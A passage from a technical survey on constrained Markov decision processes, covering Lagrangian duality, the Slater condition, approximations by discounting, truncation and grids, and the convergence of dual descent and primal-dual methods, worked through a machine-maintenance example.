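Raising the price lowers always-fast's score, because that policy exceeds the threshold by 0.1103, and raises always-slow's score, because that policy is 0.1174 below it.

### The dual program

The dual function $D(\lambda)=\max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda)$ is the largest Lagrangian value that any policy can reach with multipliers $\lambda\ge 0$. A feasible policy has $J_i\le d_i$ for every constraint, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its reward. Hence $D(\lambda)$ is an upper bound on the best constrained reward for every such $\lambda$. The dual problem is to find the lowest of these bounds, and the duality gap is the difference between that bound and the best constrained reward.

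For every $\lambda$, one of the machine's two deterministic policies is optimal for the priced problem, so the dual function is the larger of the two lines above. At $\lambda=1$ always-fast is better and the bound is 1.269. At $\lambda=3$ always-slow is better and the bound is 1.270. The dual function reaches its minimum, 1.156, where the lines cross at $\lambda=73/36\approx2.028$. This equals the linear program's optimum, so the duality gap is zero.

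The gap is zero in every feasible finite CMDP, because a linear program with an optimal solution has the same optimal value as its dual. The dual has a value $W(s)$ for each flow-balance equation and a multiplier for each threshold:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\min_{W,\;\lambda\ge0}\quad & (1-\gamma)\sum_s\mu(s)\,W(s)+\sum_i\lambda_i d_i\\
\text{subject to}\quad & W(s)\ge r_\lambda(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,W(s')\quad\text{for every } s,a.
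\end{aligned}
$$

For fixed $\lambda$, the smallest $W$ that satisfies the inequalities is the optimal value function of the priced MDP, so the program solves the priced MDP and chooses the prices at the same time. For the machine, $W$ is 7.5 in the working state and 4.722 in the broken state, and the objective is $0.1\times7.5+0.2\times2.028=1.156$.

The result is less obvious in terms of policies, because the problem may not be convex in the policy, and for a general non-convex problem the dual gives only an upper bound on the optimal value. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* (2022) gives a CMDP in which the reward is not concave in the policy's parameters and the set of feasible parameters is not convex. Even the machine's cost is a concave function of the probability $p$ of running fast, whereas a convex program needs convex costs.

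Choosing between policies with a coin toss at the start of the run supplies the missing convexity. Let $v(d)$ be the best reward at threshold $d$, and take the best policies for two thresholds. If a fair coin decides which one to run, the resulting cost and reward are the averages of the two policies' costs and rewards. The best reward at the average threshold is therefore at least the average of the two best rewards, so $v$ is concave.

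For the machine, $v(d)=0.75+2.028\,d$ for thresholds between 0.083 and 0.310, and $v(d)=1.379$ above that. The optimal multiplier is the slope of $v$, the extra reward per unit of broken time added to the threshold. If the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.25, the optimal reward rises by $2.028\times0.05=0.101$. Tercan and Ozay use a dual solution in this way to bound the optimal value after the thresholds change, without solving the problem again. Since $v$ is concave, the bound can be too high but never too low. For a threshold of 0.35, it gives 1.460, and the true value is 1.379.

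Restricting the operator to deterministic stationary policies creates a duality gap. The dual function does not change, because one of these policies already maximizes the Lagrangian at each price, but the best feasible reward falls to 0.917. The dual optimum is still 1.156, so the gap is 0.238, computed from unrounded values.

### What the Slater condition adds

In a finite CMDP, feasibility alone is enough for a zero gap. The Slater condition additionally keeps the optimal multipliers bounded. Suppose a policy $\bar\pi$ satisfies every constraint with a margin of at least $\xi>0$, and let $\lambda^*$ be an optimal vector of multipliers. Writing $J_r^*$ for the best constrained reward, we have

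$$J_r^*=D(\lambda^*)\ \ge\ L(\bar\pi,\lambda^*)\ \ge\ J_r(\bar\pi)+\xi\sum_i\lambda_i^*.$$

The equality is the zero gap. The first inequality holds because $D$ is a maximum over all policies, and the second because each constraint contributes a credit of at least $\xi\lambda_i^*$. Rearranging gives

$$\sum_i\lambda_i^*\ \le\ \frac{J_r^*-J_r(\bar\pi)}{\xi}\ \le\ \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\xi},$$

the range of the rewards divided by the Slater gap. With rewards between 0 and 1 the bound is simply $1/\xi$, the form that *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) uses for several constraints.

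For the machine, the always-slow policy has a margin of 0.1174, and the sharper bound is $(1.1556-0.9174)/0.1174=2.028$, which equals the optimal multiplier. But computing this bound requires the optimal reward, which isn't known in advance. The reward range of 2 gives a looser bound of 17.0, which still lets an algorithm ignore all multipliers above 17.

If the threshold were exactly always-slow's cost of 0.0826, the problem would still be feasible and the duality gap would still be zero. But the Slater gap would also be zero, and the dual function would equal 0.9174 at every price from 2.028 upwards, so arbitrarily large prices would be optimal. At a lower threshold, no policy would be feasible, and the dual function would fall without limit as the price grew.

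### Why the right price can leave the policy open

For the machine, adding a fixed price to the reward and solving an ordinary MDP does not replace the constraint, even though the dual problem finds the right price. At any price below 2.028, the only optimal policy is always-fast, which breaks the limit. At any price above 2.028, the only optimal policy is always-slow, which leaves more than half of the permitted broken time unused. A designer who gradually raised the penalty would see the broken time jump from 0.310 to 0.083.

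At a price of exactly 2.028, every policy gets the same score, because they all lie on the line $J_r=0.75+2.028\,J_c$. The best constrained policy, which runs fast with probability $4/9$, is therefore optimal for the priced problem, but so is every other policy. A solver that returns a deterministic policy will either always run fast, which breaks the limit, or never run fast, which earns less than the best constrained policy.

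*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob chooses uniformly at random, Alice has the same expected winnings whatever she does. But unless she also plays uniformly, Bob can gain by changing his strategy. For example, if she always plays rock, he can switch to always playing paper. Similarly, the policy we want from a CMDP is one for which no change of multipliers would lower the Lagrangian. Such a policy meets every threshold, and meets it exactly wherever the multiplier is positive.

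With a known model, the operator can use this condition to finish the calculation by mixing the two deterministic policies so that the cost is exactly 0.2. The operator therefore has to use the threshold twice, first to determine the price and then to set the mixture.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the right prices are even less informative. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, and otherwise as much time as possible in a third region, $R_0$. From $R_0$ it must move to $R_1$ or $R_2$, and from either of those it can stay or return to $R_0$. Choosing between its two options with a fair coin at every step is optimal, and the agent then spends a third of its time in each region.

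We can replace the two requirements with rewards of $\lambda_1$ per step in $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ per step in $R_2$, with a reward of 1 per step in $R_0$. If both are below 1, the agent spends half its time in $R_0$, the most the map allows. If $\lambda_1$ is the largest of the three rewards, the agent stays in $R_1$ forever. If both equal 1, all policies tie, so solving the priced problem gives no information about which policy to choose.

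Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that every optimal policy of a CMDP maximises the Lagrangian at the optimal multipliers. If there is only one maximiser, it must be optimal, so the multipliers can replace the constraints. But at least one maximiser is always deterministic, so when a CMDP has only randomised solutions, some maximisers do not solve it.

Outside this setting, the constrained optimum may not even be among the tied solutions. *Position* (2025), a paper on penalties in deep learning, minimises $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ under a constraint on $\sin x$. The penalised objective $\cos x+c\sin x$ is concave for every $c\ge0$, so its minimum is at 0 or $\pi/2$, while the constrained solution lies between them.

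Two changes to the penalty avoid the tie. A designer can charge only for the excess over the threshold and give no credit for staying below it. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* proves that if the price $C$ is at least twice the optimal multiplier, then any policy with

$$J_r^*-J_r(\pi)+C\max\big(J_c(\pi)-d,\,0\big)\le\delta$$

exceeds the limit by at most $2\delta/C$. With $C=5$, always-fast scores only 0.828 and the constrained optimum is the best choice. But this penalty depends on the expected total cost of the whole policy, so we can't write it as a reward per step, and the problem is no longer an ordinary MDP.

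The other change is to add a small reward for randomising. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus of $\tau$ times the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, a measure of how random they are. This makes the optimal policy unique at every price and removes the kink from the dual function. For the machine with $\tau=0.1$, running fast with probability $4/9$ becomes the only optimal policy at a price of 2.037. Small errors in the price also matter less. At a price of 2.1, the probability falls only to about 0.40. In general the bonus changes the problem slightly, and the designer still has to find the price.

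### Changing the price during the run

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues respond to the tie by letting the price vary while the agent acts. They treat the multiplier as part of the state and train one policy $\pi(s,\lambda)$ that maximises the Lagrangian for every value of $\lambda$. This is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r_\lambda$. During the actual run, the agent follows this policy for an epoch of $T_0$ steps with the price fixed at $\lambda_k$, then updates the price. For a cost with an upper limit, as in the machine, the update is

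$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\Big(0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(\bar c_k-d)\Big),$$

where $\bar c_k$ is the average cost in the epoch and $\eta$ is a step size. The price acts as a memory of how far the run has exceeded its limit so far, and once it is high enough, the agent switches to a cheaper policy.

Their theorem assumes that the Slater condition holds, that $|c-d|\le B$ at every step, and that each epoch's average cost is an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run cost. Under these assumptions, the long-run average cost meets the limit with probability one, and the expected long-run average reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the optimum. The cost guarantee is stronger than a limit on the expected cost because it holds for almost every run. But possibly none of the policies $\pi(\cdot,\lambda_k)$ is close to optimal, so the agent can't stop updating and keep the latest one.

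In their three-region example, the agent switched between always leaving $R_1$ and always staying there, and its share of time in $R_1$ still averaged exactly one third. They also tested a larger problem in which the agent had to monitor four regions on a square for at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of the time. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements.

For the machine under long-run averages, the critical price is 1.75. If $\eta=0.1$ and the epochs are long enough for the averages to be accurate, each fast epoch raises the price by 0.0133 and each slow epoch lowers it by 0.0109. In the long run the operator therefore runs the machine fast in 45 percent of the epochs, which gives a broken share of 0.2 and the optimal reward of 1.1. However, if the price starts at zero, the operator runs the machine fast for about the first 131 epochs and exceeds the limit throughout. A long-run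 average ignores this initial period, but a discounted cost would come almost entirely from it. With $\eta=1$ the period shrinks to about 13 epochs, but the guaranteed upper bound on the loss of reward grows from 0.032 to 0.32.

*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) adds cumulative constraint information to the state instead of a multiplier, and adjusts the reward by a bounded amount as this quantity changes. An earlier method it discusses sets the reward to minus infinity once the budget runs out, to keep every run within the limit.

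### Continuous states and parametrised policies

When states and actions are continuous, the problem is no longer a finite linear program. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is still zero if the sets of states and actions are compact (closed and bounded), the rewards and costs are bounded, and the Slater condition holds. The proof shows that $v$ is concave, using Vivek Borkar's 1988 result that the occupation measures form a convex, compact set. It also uses the Slater condition, which the proof for the finite case does not.

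The theorem allows every possible policy, whereas a program has to choose among policies with finitely many parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. Paternain and colleagues call a family of policies $\epsilon$-universal if, for any policy, some member of the family has action probabilities that differ from it by at most $\epsilon$ in total in every state. For such a family, the dual value $D_\theta^*$ satisfies

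$$J_r^*\ \ge\ D_\theta^*\ \ge\ J_r^*-\Big(B_r+B_c\sum_i\lambda_{\epsilon,i}^*\Big)\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $B_r$ and $B_c$ bound the size of the rewards and costs, and $\lambda_\epsilon^*$ is the optimal multiplier vector after tightening every threshold by $B_c\,\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The bound above is correct for the normalised totals used here. Their paper states the same bound for unnormalised sums, which need another factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

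The bound can be very loose. For the machine with $\epsilon=0.01$, it allows a loss of $(2+2.028)\times0.1=0.40$, about a third of the optimal reward. If $\epsilon$ is above about 0.0117, the tightening is at least as large as the Slater gap and the bound becomes vacuous. In a grid experiment, an agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge with 99 percent probability. The duality gap practically vanished when the researchers maximised the Lagrangian exactly with a detailed policy, and it grew as they made the policy treat larger blocks of the grid alike.

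Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most neural policies are not $\epsilon$-universal, because the network outputs only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. This is a serious limitation for CMDPs, because the optimal policy may have to randomise between two very different actions, and a bell curve centred between them would mostly choose other actions. They also conclude that solving the dual problem gives the same result as solving the original problem directly. This is true of the optimal value, but two years later the same four researchers used the three-region example to show that it is not true of the policy.

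All of these results assume a single transition model. If a policy has to meet its limits under a range of transition probabilities, the duality gap can be positive. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example of a positive gap that disappears when the range shrinks to a single model.

Infinitely many states also require care when the model is exact, because an infinite linear program and its dual can have different values even if both are feasible. In *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, Altman (1998) treats countably many states and total expected costs, with discounted costs as a special case. He derives a dual linear program for two kinds of process: transient processes, which spend only a finite expected time in each state, and processes with a uniform Lyapunov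 function, which is roughly a bound on the remaining time or cost that holds under every policy. He proves that, under suitable conditions, the dual has the same value as the original program.

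## Which approximations of the problem did Altman prove to converge?

A CMDP with infinitely many states leads to a linear program with infinitely many unknowns, which no general method can solve exactly in finitely many steps. In practice we solve a simpler problem and need to know how close its answer is to the right one. In the third part of his book, Altman studies three such approximations: using a discount factor near one to approximate the long-run average, a long finite horizon to approximate an infinite one, and a finite part of the state space to approximate the whole. The optimal values and the optimal policies both converge in all three, under different conditions for each.

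A short argument, cruder than the published proofs, shows where most of the conditions come from. Suppose that moving from the true problem to an approximate one changes the expected reward and expected cost of every stationary policy by at most $e$. As before, $v(d)$ is the best true reward at threshold $d$. Let $v_n(d)$ be the best reward in the approximate problem. A policy whose true cost is at most $d-e$ is feasible in the approximate problem, and the best policy of the approximate problem has a true cost of at most $d+e$. Therefore

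$$v(d-e)-e\ \le\ v_n(d)\ \le\ v(d+e)+e.$$

As $e$ shrinks, both bounds approach $v(d)$, provided $v$ does not jump at $d$. Since $v$ is concave, it can jump only at the lowest feasible threshold, and the Slater condition ensures that $d$ is above that threshold. The other conditions, on recurrence or on how fast costs can grow, ensure that $e$ is small for all policies at once.

### A discount factor close to one

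For a machine that starts out working, a broken share of 0.2 requires $\gamma b=0.25$, where $b$ is the breakdown probability per working step. For $\gamma\ge0.5$, the best probability of running fast is therefore $0.625/\gamma-0.25$, and the best reward is $0.6+0.5/\gamma$. The same calculation for a machine that starts out broken gives the other columns.

| Discount factor | Fast probability, working start | Fast probability, broken start | Best reward, working start | Best reward, broken start |
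|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.444 | 0.097 | 1.156 | 0.878 |
| 0.99 | 0.381 | 0.350 | 1.105 | 1.080 |
| 0.999 | 0.376 | 0.372 | 1.101 | 1.098 |
| Long-run average | 0.375 | 0.375 | 1.100 | 1.100 |

Both starting states lead to the same limit because the machine keeps returning to them under every stationary policy. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first step gets only one percent of the total weight.

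The values also can't oscillate as the discount factor approaches one, at least in a finite CMDP. The linear program has finitely many corners, and the coordinates and reward of each are ratios of polynomials in $\gamma$. The discount factors therefore split into finitely many intervals, and on each interval either the problem is infeasible or a single such ratio gives the best reward. The machine has two intervals. When $\gamma$ is below 0.5, the always-fast policy is feasible and the best reward is $2/(1+0.5\gamma)$.

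Without slack, convergence can fail completely. Suppose the threshold is $1/11$, exactly the long-run fraction of time the machine is broken under the always-slow policy. The long-run average problem is then feasible, but if the machine starts broken, the initial repair pushes the discounted cost of every policy above $1/11$, so the discounted problem is infeasible at every discount factor below one.

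The limit is also more delicate when different starting states can lead to different groups of states that the process never leaves. Haviv's example is such a case, and at $\gamma=1$ the linear program gave a false optimum. Avrachenkov, Filar and colleagues (2016), in *Singularly perturbed linear programs and Markov decision processes*, treat this as a general property of linear programs whose coefficients depend on a small number $\varepsilon$. If the equations lose rank at $\varepsilon=0$, meaning that some of them become redundant, the set of solutions can jump. A jump can also occur at full rank if no solution of the limiting equations makes every unknown strictly positive. Their remedy is to keep the equations at $\varepsilon=0$ and add those that come from the terms of first order in $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=1-\gamma$, the flow-balance equations then give a second set of unknowns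 $\sigma\ge0$ and the conditions

$$
\begin{aligned}
\sum_a\rho(s,a)&=\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\rho(s',a'),\\
\sum_a\rho(s,a)+\sum_a\sigma(s,a)&=\mu(s)+\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\sigma(s',a')
\end{aligned}
$$

for every state $s$. The unknowns $\sigma$ track how probability flows from the starting state into the groups where the process finally settles. In Haviv's example they force the process to spend half of its expected long-run time in chain 1, so the false optimum disappears. Altman had conjectured in 2006 that the discounted and long-run programs were related in this way.

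Tidball, Lombardi and colleagues, including Altman, prove convergence from discounted to average costs for this general case with several closed groups of states in *Continuity of optimal values and solutions for control of Markov chains* (2000). They use Γ-convergence, a type of convergence for functions that is designed to make their minima converge too. They also prove that some suboptimal policies are robust to changes in the discount factor.

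The machine example shows why one might prefer a slightly suboptimal policy. The best policy for a discount factor of 0.99 and a machine that starts out working has a long-run broken share of 0.2016, just over the limit. Running fast with probability 0.36 earns a long-run average of 1.093 instead of 1.100, but it meets the limit both in the long run and, at every discount factor from 0.995 upwards, from either starting state.

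An operator can also correct the optimal policy of the limit problem, as Altman does in *Asymptotic properties of constrained Markov decision processes* to construct almost optimal policies for the approximating problems. The simplest correction is a mixture policy. If the limit policy exceeds the threshold $d$ by $e$ in the problem at hand, and another policy stays below it by $\xi$, then choosing the second policy with probability $e/(e+\xi)$ at the start makes the expected cost exactly $d$. The loss of reward is at most that probability times the range of the rewards.

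For example, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a broken start, the limit policy, which runs fast with probability 0.375, has a discounted cost of 0.2064, compared with 0.0992 for always-slow. If the operator chooses always-slow with probability 0.06 and the limit policy otherwise, the cost falls to 0.2 and the reward is 1.080, which is the optimum to three decimal places. In larger problems the correction usually reduces the reward, but the loss goes to zero as $e$ does.

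### A long horizon

With discounting, cutting the problem off after $H$ steps removes a total weight of $\gamma^H$, whatever the policy. At a discount factor of 0.9, this is 0.35 for 10 steps, 0.005 for 50 and less than 0.00003 for 100. Convergence therefore needs no recurrence condition when rewards and costs are bounded. Altman's 1993 paper allows costs without an upper bound, so a small remaining weight doesn't guarantee a small error, because costs could grow faster than the weights shrink.

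The optimal policy of a finite-horizon problem is usually not stationary. At the last step the operator should always run the machine fast, since any resulting breakdown would happen too late to be counted. Repeating that action forever in the infinite problem would exceed the limit, so the operator needs a rule for what to do after step $H$.

Always running slow is a safe choice. Its discounted cost from a broken machine is 0.174, so switching to it after 50 steps adds at most $0.174\times0.9^{50}=0.0009$ to the total cost. The operator can solve the 50-step problem with a threshold of 0.1991, follow that solution for 50 steps and run slow from then on. This policy is feasible for the infinite problem. Tightening the threshold lowers the reward by at most 0.002, at the multiplier of 2.028 found earlier, and ignoring rewards after step 50 lowers it by at most another 0.010, so the policy's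 reward is within about 0.012 of the optimal 1.156.

Long-run averages don't discount later steps, so convergence depends on how quickly the effect of the starting state fades. Under the policy that runs fast with probability 0.375, the average broken share over $H$ steps is about $0.2-0.16/H$ from a working start and $0.2+0.64/H$ from a broken one. With 100 steps and a broken start this is 0.2064, which is above 0.2 by the same amount as with a discount factor of 0.99, and a mixture policy can correct it in the same way.

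When a policy depends on time, its average cost may never settle. For example, an operator could run the machine fast for one step, slow for the next 10, fast for the next 100, and so on, making each block ten times as long as the last. The average broken share would then keep swinging between about 0.11 and 0.31. For this reason, *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Saldi, 2018), like much of the literature, defines a long-run cost as the limit superior of the averages, the highest level to which they keep returning. Under this definition, the operator's policy has a cost of about 0.31.

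### A finite part of an infinite state space

A queue with no maximum length has infinitely many states. To truncate it, we choose a level $N$ and decide what happens when the queue would grow beyond $N$. *Age of Information Optimization for Status Updates in Integrated Sensing and Communication* (2026) describes a common approach. In the calculation, a transition that would leave the finite set goes to its boundary instead. During operation, the controller treats any state beyond the boundary as a boundary state. The paper also derives a closed-form error bound that can be used to find the smallest level that meets a given tolerance.

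In *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* (1994), Altman gives two truncation schemes for CMDPs with countably many states and actions. He proves that optimal values and policies converge for both discounted and long-run average costs, even when per-step costs are unbounded. His book adds more such algorithms, each leading to a finite linear program.

Truncation can fail when the costs in the removed states are too large. Suppose a queue starts empty and gains at most one customer per step, holding $n$ customers costs $1.2^n$ per step, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the controller lets the queue grow at every step, each step adds $0.9\times1.2=1.08$ times as much discounted cost as the one before, so the true total is infinite, but every truncated model gives a finite total.

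If the holding cost is $1.05^n$, the corresponding ratio is 0.945 and the sum converges. Queue lengths of 100 or more contribute less than 0.007 to the cost of any policy. Contraction conditions generalize this requirement. Some function of the state must bound the cost, and that function's discounted expected value must shrink by a fixed factor at each step under every action.

For long-run averages there is no discount factor to help, so the process itself has to pull back from large states. A Lyapunov function can establish this. Take a queue in which a customer arrives with probability 0.3 at each step and, if anyone is waiting, a service finishes with probability 0.5. Consider the quantity $1.5^n$. When the queue is not empty, its expected value falls by about 4.2 percent per step, and when the queue is empty, it rises by 0.15. In the long run the rises and falls must balance, so the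 share of time with $N$ or more customers is at most

$$\frac{0.15}{0.0417\times1.5^N}.$$

For $N=30$ this is less than one part in 50,000. Baumann and Sandmann (2015), in *Bounded truncation error for long-run averages in infinite Markov chains*, use conditions of this kind to find a finite set of states that keeps the error within a limit fixed in advance. Their chains have no controller, whereas in a CMDP the inequality must hold for every action, as with Altman's uniform Lyapunov functions. If the controller could also serve more slowly, with a completion probability of 0.2, customers would arrive faster than they left. The true queue would grow without limit, but the queue in a model truncated at 30 would never exceed 30 customers.

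The infinite problem is sometimes easier to solve because it has no boundary. A finite queue can fill up, and the best decision when it is nearly full may differ from the best decision elsewhere. Altman's 1994 paper therefore also approximates in the other direction, using the optimal policy for the infinite problem to construct an almost optimal policy for a large finite one. It applies this method to a server shared among $K$ finite queues under constraints.

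By letting the truncation level grow, Altman (1993) also proved that an infinite problem with $m$ constraints has an optimal stationary policy with at most $m+1$ randomisations, one more than in the finite case. Feinberg and Shwartz later showed that $m$ randomisations are enough for discounted costs.

### Continuous states on a grid

Temperature, wear and water level are continuous, so dropping large values still leaves infinitely many states. Saldi replaces such a state space with a finite grid. Each state belongs to the cell of its nearest grid point, and the finite model averages the true transition probabilities and costs over each cell. Solving the finite model gives a policy that sets action probabilities at each grid point, and the controller uses those probabilities throughout the point's cell.

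The state and action sets must be compact, the costs must be continuous, and some policy must satisfy every constraint strictly. For discounted problems, the optimal value then converges if the distribution of the next state is weakly continuous, so that a small change in state or action shifts probability only a short distance. Saldi's example inventory and reservoir models meet this condition whenever the equation for the next state is continuous, even without noise.

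According to Saldi, earlier work on uncountable state spaces had proved only that the values converge. An operator also needs a feasible policy, so a good estimate of the optimal value is of limited use on its own. To obtain such a policy, Saldi requires continuity in total variation, which means that a small change in the state changes the probability of every event only slightly. A system without noise usually fails this condition, because two neighbouring states lead with certainty to different points. In the examples, noise with a continuous density is enough to meet it.

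As in the finite-horizon example, the controller lowers every threshold by a small $\varepsilon$. It then solves the finite model and extends the resulting policy to the original one. If the grid is fine enough, the policy's true costs differ from its costs in the finite model by less than $\varepsilon$, so it meets the original thresholds. For any tolerance $\kappa$, some choice of $\varepsilon$ and grid gives a feasible policy within $\kappa$ of the optimum.

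The same result holds for long-run averages under a strong recurrence condition. At every step, the next state must have at least a fixed positive probability of being drawn from one distribution that is the same for all states and actions. The effect of the starting state then decays geometrically. Additive noise with a strictly positive density meets this condition on a compact state space.

Explicit rates require Lipschitz conditions, which bound how fast the costs and the transition distribution change with the state. For states in $k$ dimensions and a grid of $N$ points, Saldi proves for discounted costs that

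$$|v_N-v|\ \le\ \frac{4\alpha\,(K_r+m\Lambda K_c)}{1-\gamma K_P}\,N^{-1/k}.$$

The constant $\alpha$ depends on the size and shape of the state space. $K_r$ and $K_c$ are the Lipschitz constants of the objective and the constraint costs, and $\Lambda$ bounds the multipliers and grows as the Slater gap shrinks. $K_P$ measures how far apart the next-state distributions of two nearby states can be, relative to the distance between the states, and the bound requires $\gamma K_P<1$. For long-run averages, the rate has an extra logarithmic factor.

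The feasible policy converges at the same rate. To stay within $\kappa$ of the optimum, it is enough to lower each threshold by $\kappa/(3\Lambda)$ and use a number of grid points proportional to $(1/\kappa)^k$. Halving $\kappa$ therefore doubles the number of grid points in one dimension and multiplies it by 1,024 in ten dimensions, which limits the method to systems with few state variables. These rates describe the number of grid points, not the running time. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* claims the first proof that constrained problems with continuous states can be approximated in polynomial time.

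All of these constructions use the true transition model. The operator needs the breakdown probabilities 0.5 and 0.1 to find the limit policy, and the Lyapunov bound for the queue uses its true arrival and service probabilities. Every entry of Saldi's finite model is an integral over the true transition probabilities. A finer grid reduces the error from discretising these probabilities but does not correct errors in the probabilities themselves.

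## Do multiplier-based algorithms converge when the model is exact?

They do, but the standard theorems prove convergence for the average of all the policies an algorithm produces. The final policy can be far from optimal no matter how long the algorithm runs. For the machine, the simplest of these algorithms switches forever between the always-fast and always-slow policies, although the mixture of its policies approaches the optimum. A small change to the problem stops the switching, but it introduces a small error and requires more computation.

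The linear program already solves a finite CMDP with a known model, but it has a row for every state, so a large problem takes a lot of computation. One reason to use multiplier methods instead is that they can use dynamic programming. *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods* adds that searching over policies directly still works when a neural network replaces the table of action probabilities, and that a program can estimate the gradients by simulating the policy.

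Most of the theorems assume "exact gradients", meaning that the algorithm can compute the expected reward, the expected costs and their derivatives without error for any policy. In a finite CMDP it can do so by solving systems of $|S|$ linear equations whose coefficients are the true transition probabilities. The assumption therefore requires as much knowledge of the model as the linear program does. The convergence rates are stated in numbers of updates and don't cover the amount of data needed to learn the model.

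### Dual descent

Dual descent looks for the price that minimises the dual function $D(\lambda)$. In round $k$ it first solves the ordinary MDP with the reward $r_{\lambda_k}$. The solution $\pi_k$ is a best response, a policy that maximises the Lagrangian at the current price. The algorithm then raises the price if this policy costs too much and lowers it otherwise:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,g_k\big),\qquad g_k=J_c(\pi_k)-d.$$

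Calvo-Fullana and colleagues used the same rule to update the multiplier during a run. Here the algorithm applies it before any run begins, using computed costs.

Suppose the price for the machine starts at zero and the step size $\eta$ is 1. The best response is always-fast as long as the price is below 2.028, and each round of always-fast raises the price by 0.110. After 19 rounds the price is 2.097, and the best response becomes always-slow. This lowers the price by 0.117 to 1.979, which makes always-fast the best response again. From then on the two policies alternate, with always-fast occasionally appearing twice in a row. No round produces the optimal policy, which runs the machine fast with probability $4/9$.

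The mixture of all the policies so far does much better. Its cost is 0.219 after 100 rounds, 0.202 after 1,000 and 0.2002 after 10,000. In the long run, always-fast makes up 51.6 percent of the rounds, the same weight it has in the optimal mixture found earlier.

A short argument shows why this works in general. Since $\pi_k$ maximises the Lagrangian, $J_r(\pi_k)-\lambda_k g_k=D(\lambda_k)$, which is at least the best constrained reward $J_r^*$. The loss of reward in round $k$ is therefore at most $-\lambda_k g_k$. Squaring the price update gives

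$$\lambda_{k+1}^2\le\lambda_k^2+2\eta\,\lambda_k g_k+\eta^2g_k^2.$$

When we add this up over $T$ rounds, starting from $\lambda_0=0$, the squared prices in between cancel. If $|g_k|\le B$, this leaves

$$\frac1T\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\big(J_r^*-J_r(\pi_k)\big)\le\frac{\eta B^2}{2},\qquad \frac1T\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}g_k\le\frac{\lambda_T}{\eta\,T}.$$

The second bound holds because each round changes the multiplier by at least $\eta g_k$. The bound is useful only if the multiplier stays bounded, which the Slater condition ensures. Once the multiplier exceeds the range of the rewards divided by the Slater gap, every best response has a cost below $d$, so the multiplier falls. With $\eta=1/\sqrt T$, both bounds shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, so reaching accuracy $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ rounds.

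The argument doesn't limit the violation in any single round, so a large margin in one round can offset a large violation in another. Müller and colleagues call this a cancellation of errors. If we count only the violations, the machine's average excess tends to $0.516\times0.110=0.057$ instead of zero.

### Updating the policy and the price together

Dual descent solves a whole MDP in each round, then changes the multiplier slightly. A primal-dual method improves the policy by only one step before updating the multiplier. The best-known example is the natural policy gradient primal-dual method (NPG-PD), which Dongsheng Ding and colleagues introduced in 2020 and analysed further in *Convergence and sample complexity of natural policy gradient primal-dual methods*.

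An ordinary policy gradient moves the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the Lagrangian fastest. The natural policy gradient first rescales that direction by how strongly each parameter affects the action probabilities. For a policy with one parameter per state-action pair, converted into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising, the method reduces to a simple rule:

$$
\begin{aligned}
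\pi_{t+1}(a\mid s)&=\frac{\pi_t(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(\alpha A_t(s,a)\big)}{Z_t(s)},\\
\lambda_{t+1}&=\min\Big(\lambda_{\max},\ \max\big(0,\ \lambda_t+\eta\,(J_c(\pi_t)-d)\big)\Big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The advantage $A_t(s,a)$ is how much more total priced reward results from taking action $a$ once in state $s$ and then following $\pi_t$ than from following $\pi_t$ from the start. These totals are discounted but not multiplied by $1-\gamma$. The number $Z_t(s)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is set high enough to include the optimal price.

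For the machine, the advantage of fast over slow is

$$0.36\,(2.028-\lambda_t)\,\big(1-J_c(\pi_t)\big).$$

If the operator starts by choosing fast or slow with equal probability at each working step and the multiplier is zero, this value is 0.575. With $\alpha=1$, one update multiplies the odds of running fast by $e^{0.575}=1.78$, which raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.64. Once the multiplier passes 2.028, the sign changes and the updates favour slow.

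Ding and colleagues fix the number of updates $T$ in advance and choose the step sizes accordingly. For rewards between 0 and 1, their theorem, converted to the normalised totals used here, gives

$$\frac1T\sum_t\big(J_r^*-J_r(\pi_t)\big)\le\frac{7}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt T},\qquad
\frac1T\sum_t\big(J_c(\pi_t)-d\big)\le\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\Big(\frac2\xi+\frac{4\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big),$$

where $\xi$ is the Slater gap. Neither bound contains the number of states or actions. For the same scheme with ordinary gradients, Ding and colleagues could prove only a rate of $1/T^{1/4}$, with a bound that grows with the number of states and actions and an initial policy that already earns at least the constrained optimum.

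But the constants are large. For the machine, the second bound is about $64/\sqrt T$, so guaranteeing an average excess of at most 0.01 takes about 41 million updates. This is a worst-case bound, and the method may need far fewer updates, but the theorem doesn't give a practical stopping time.

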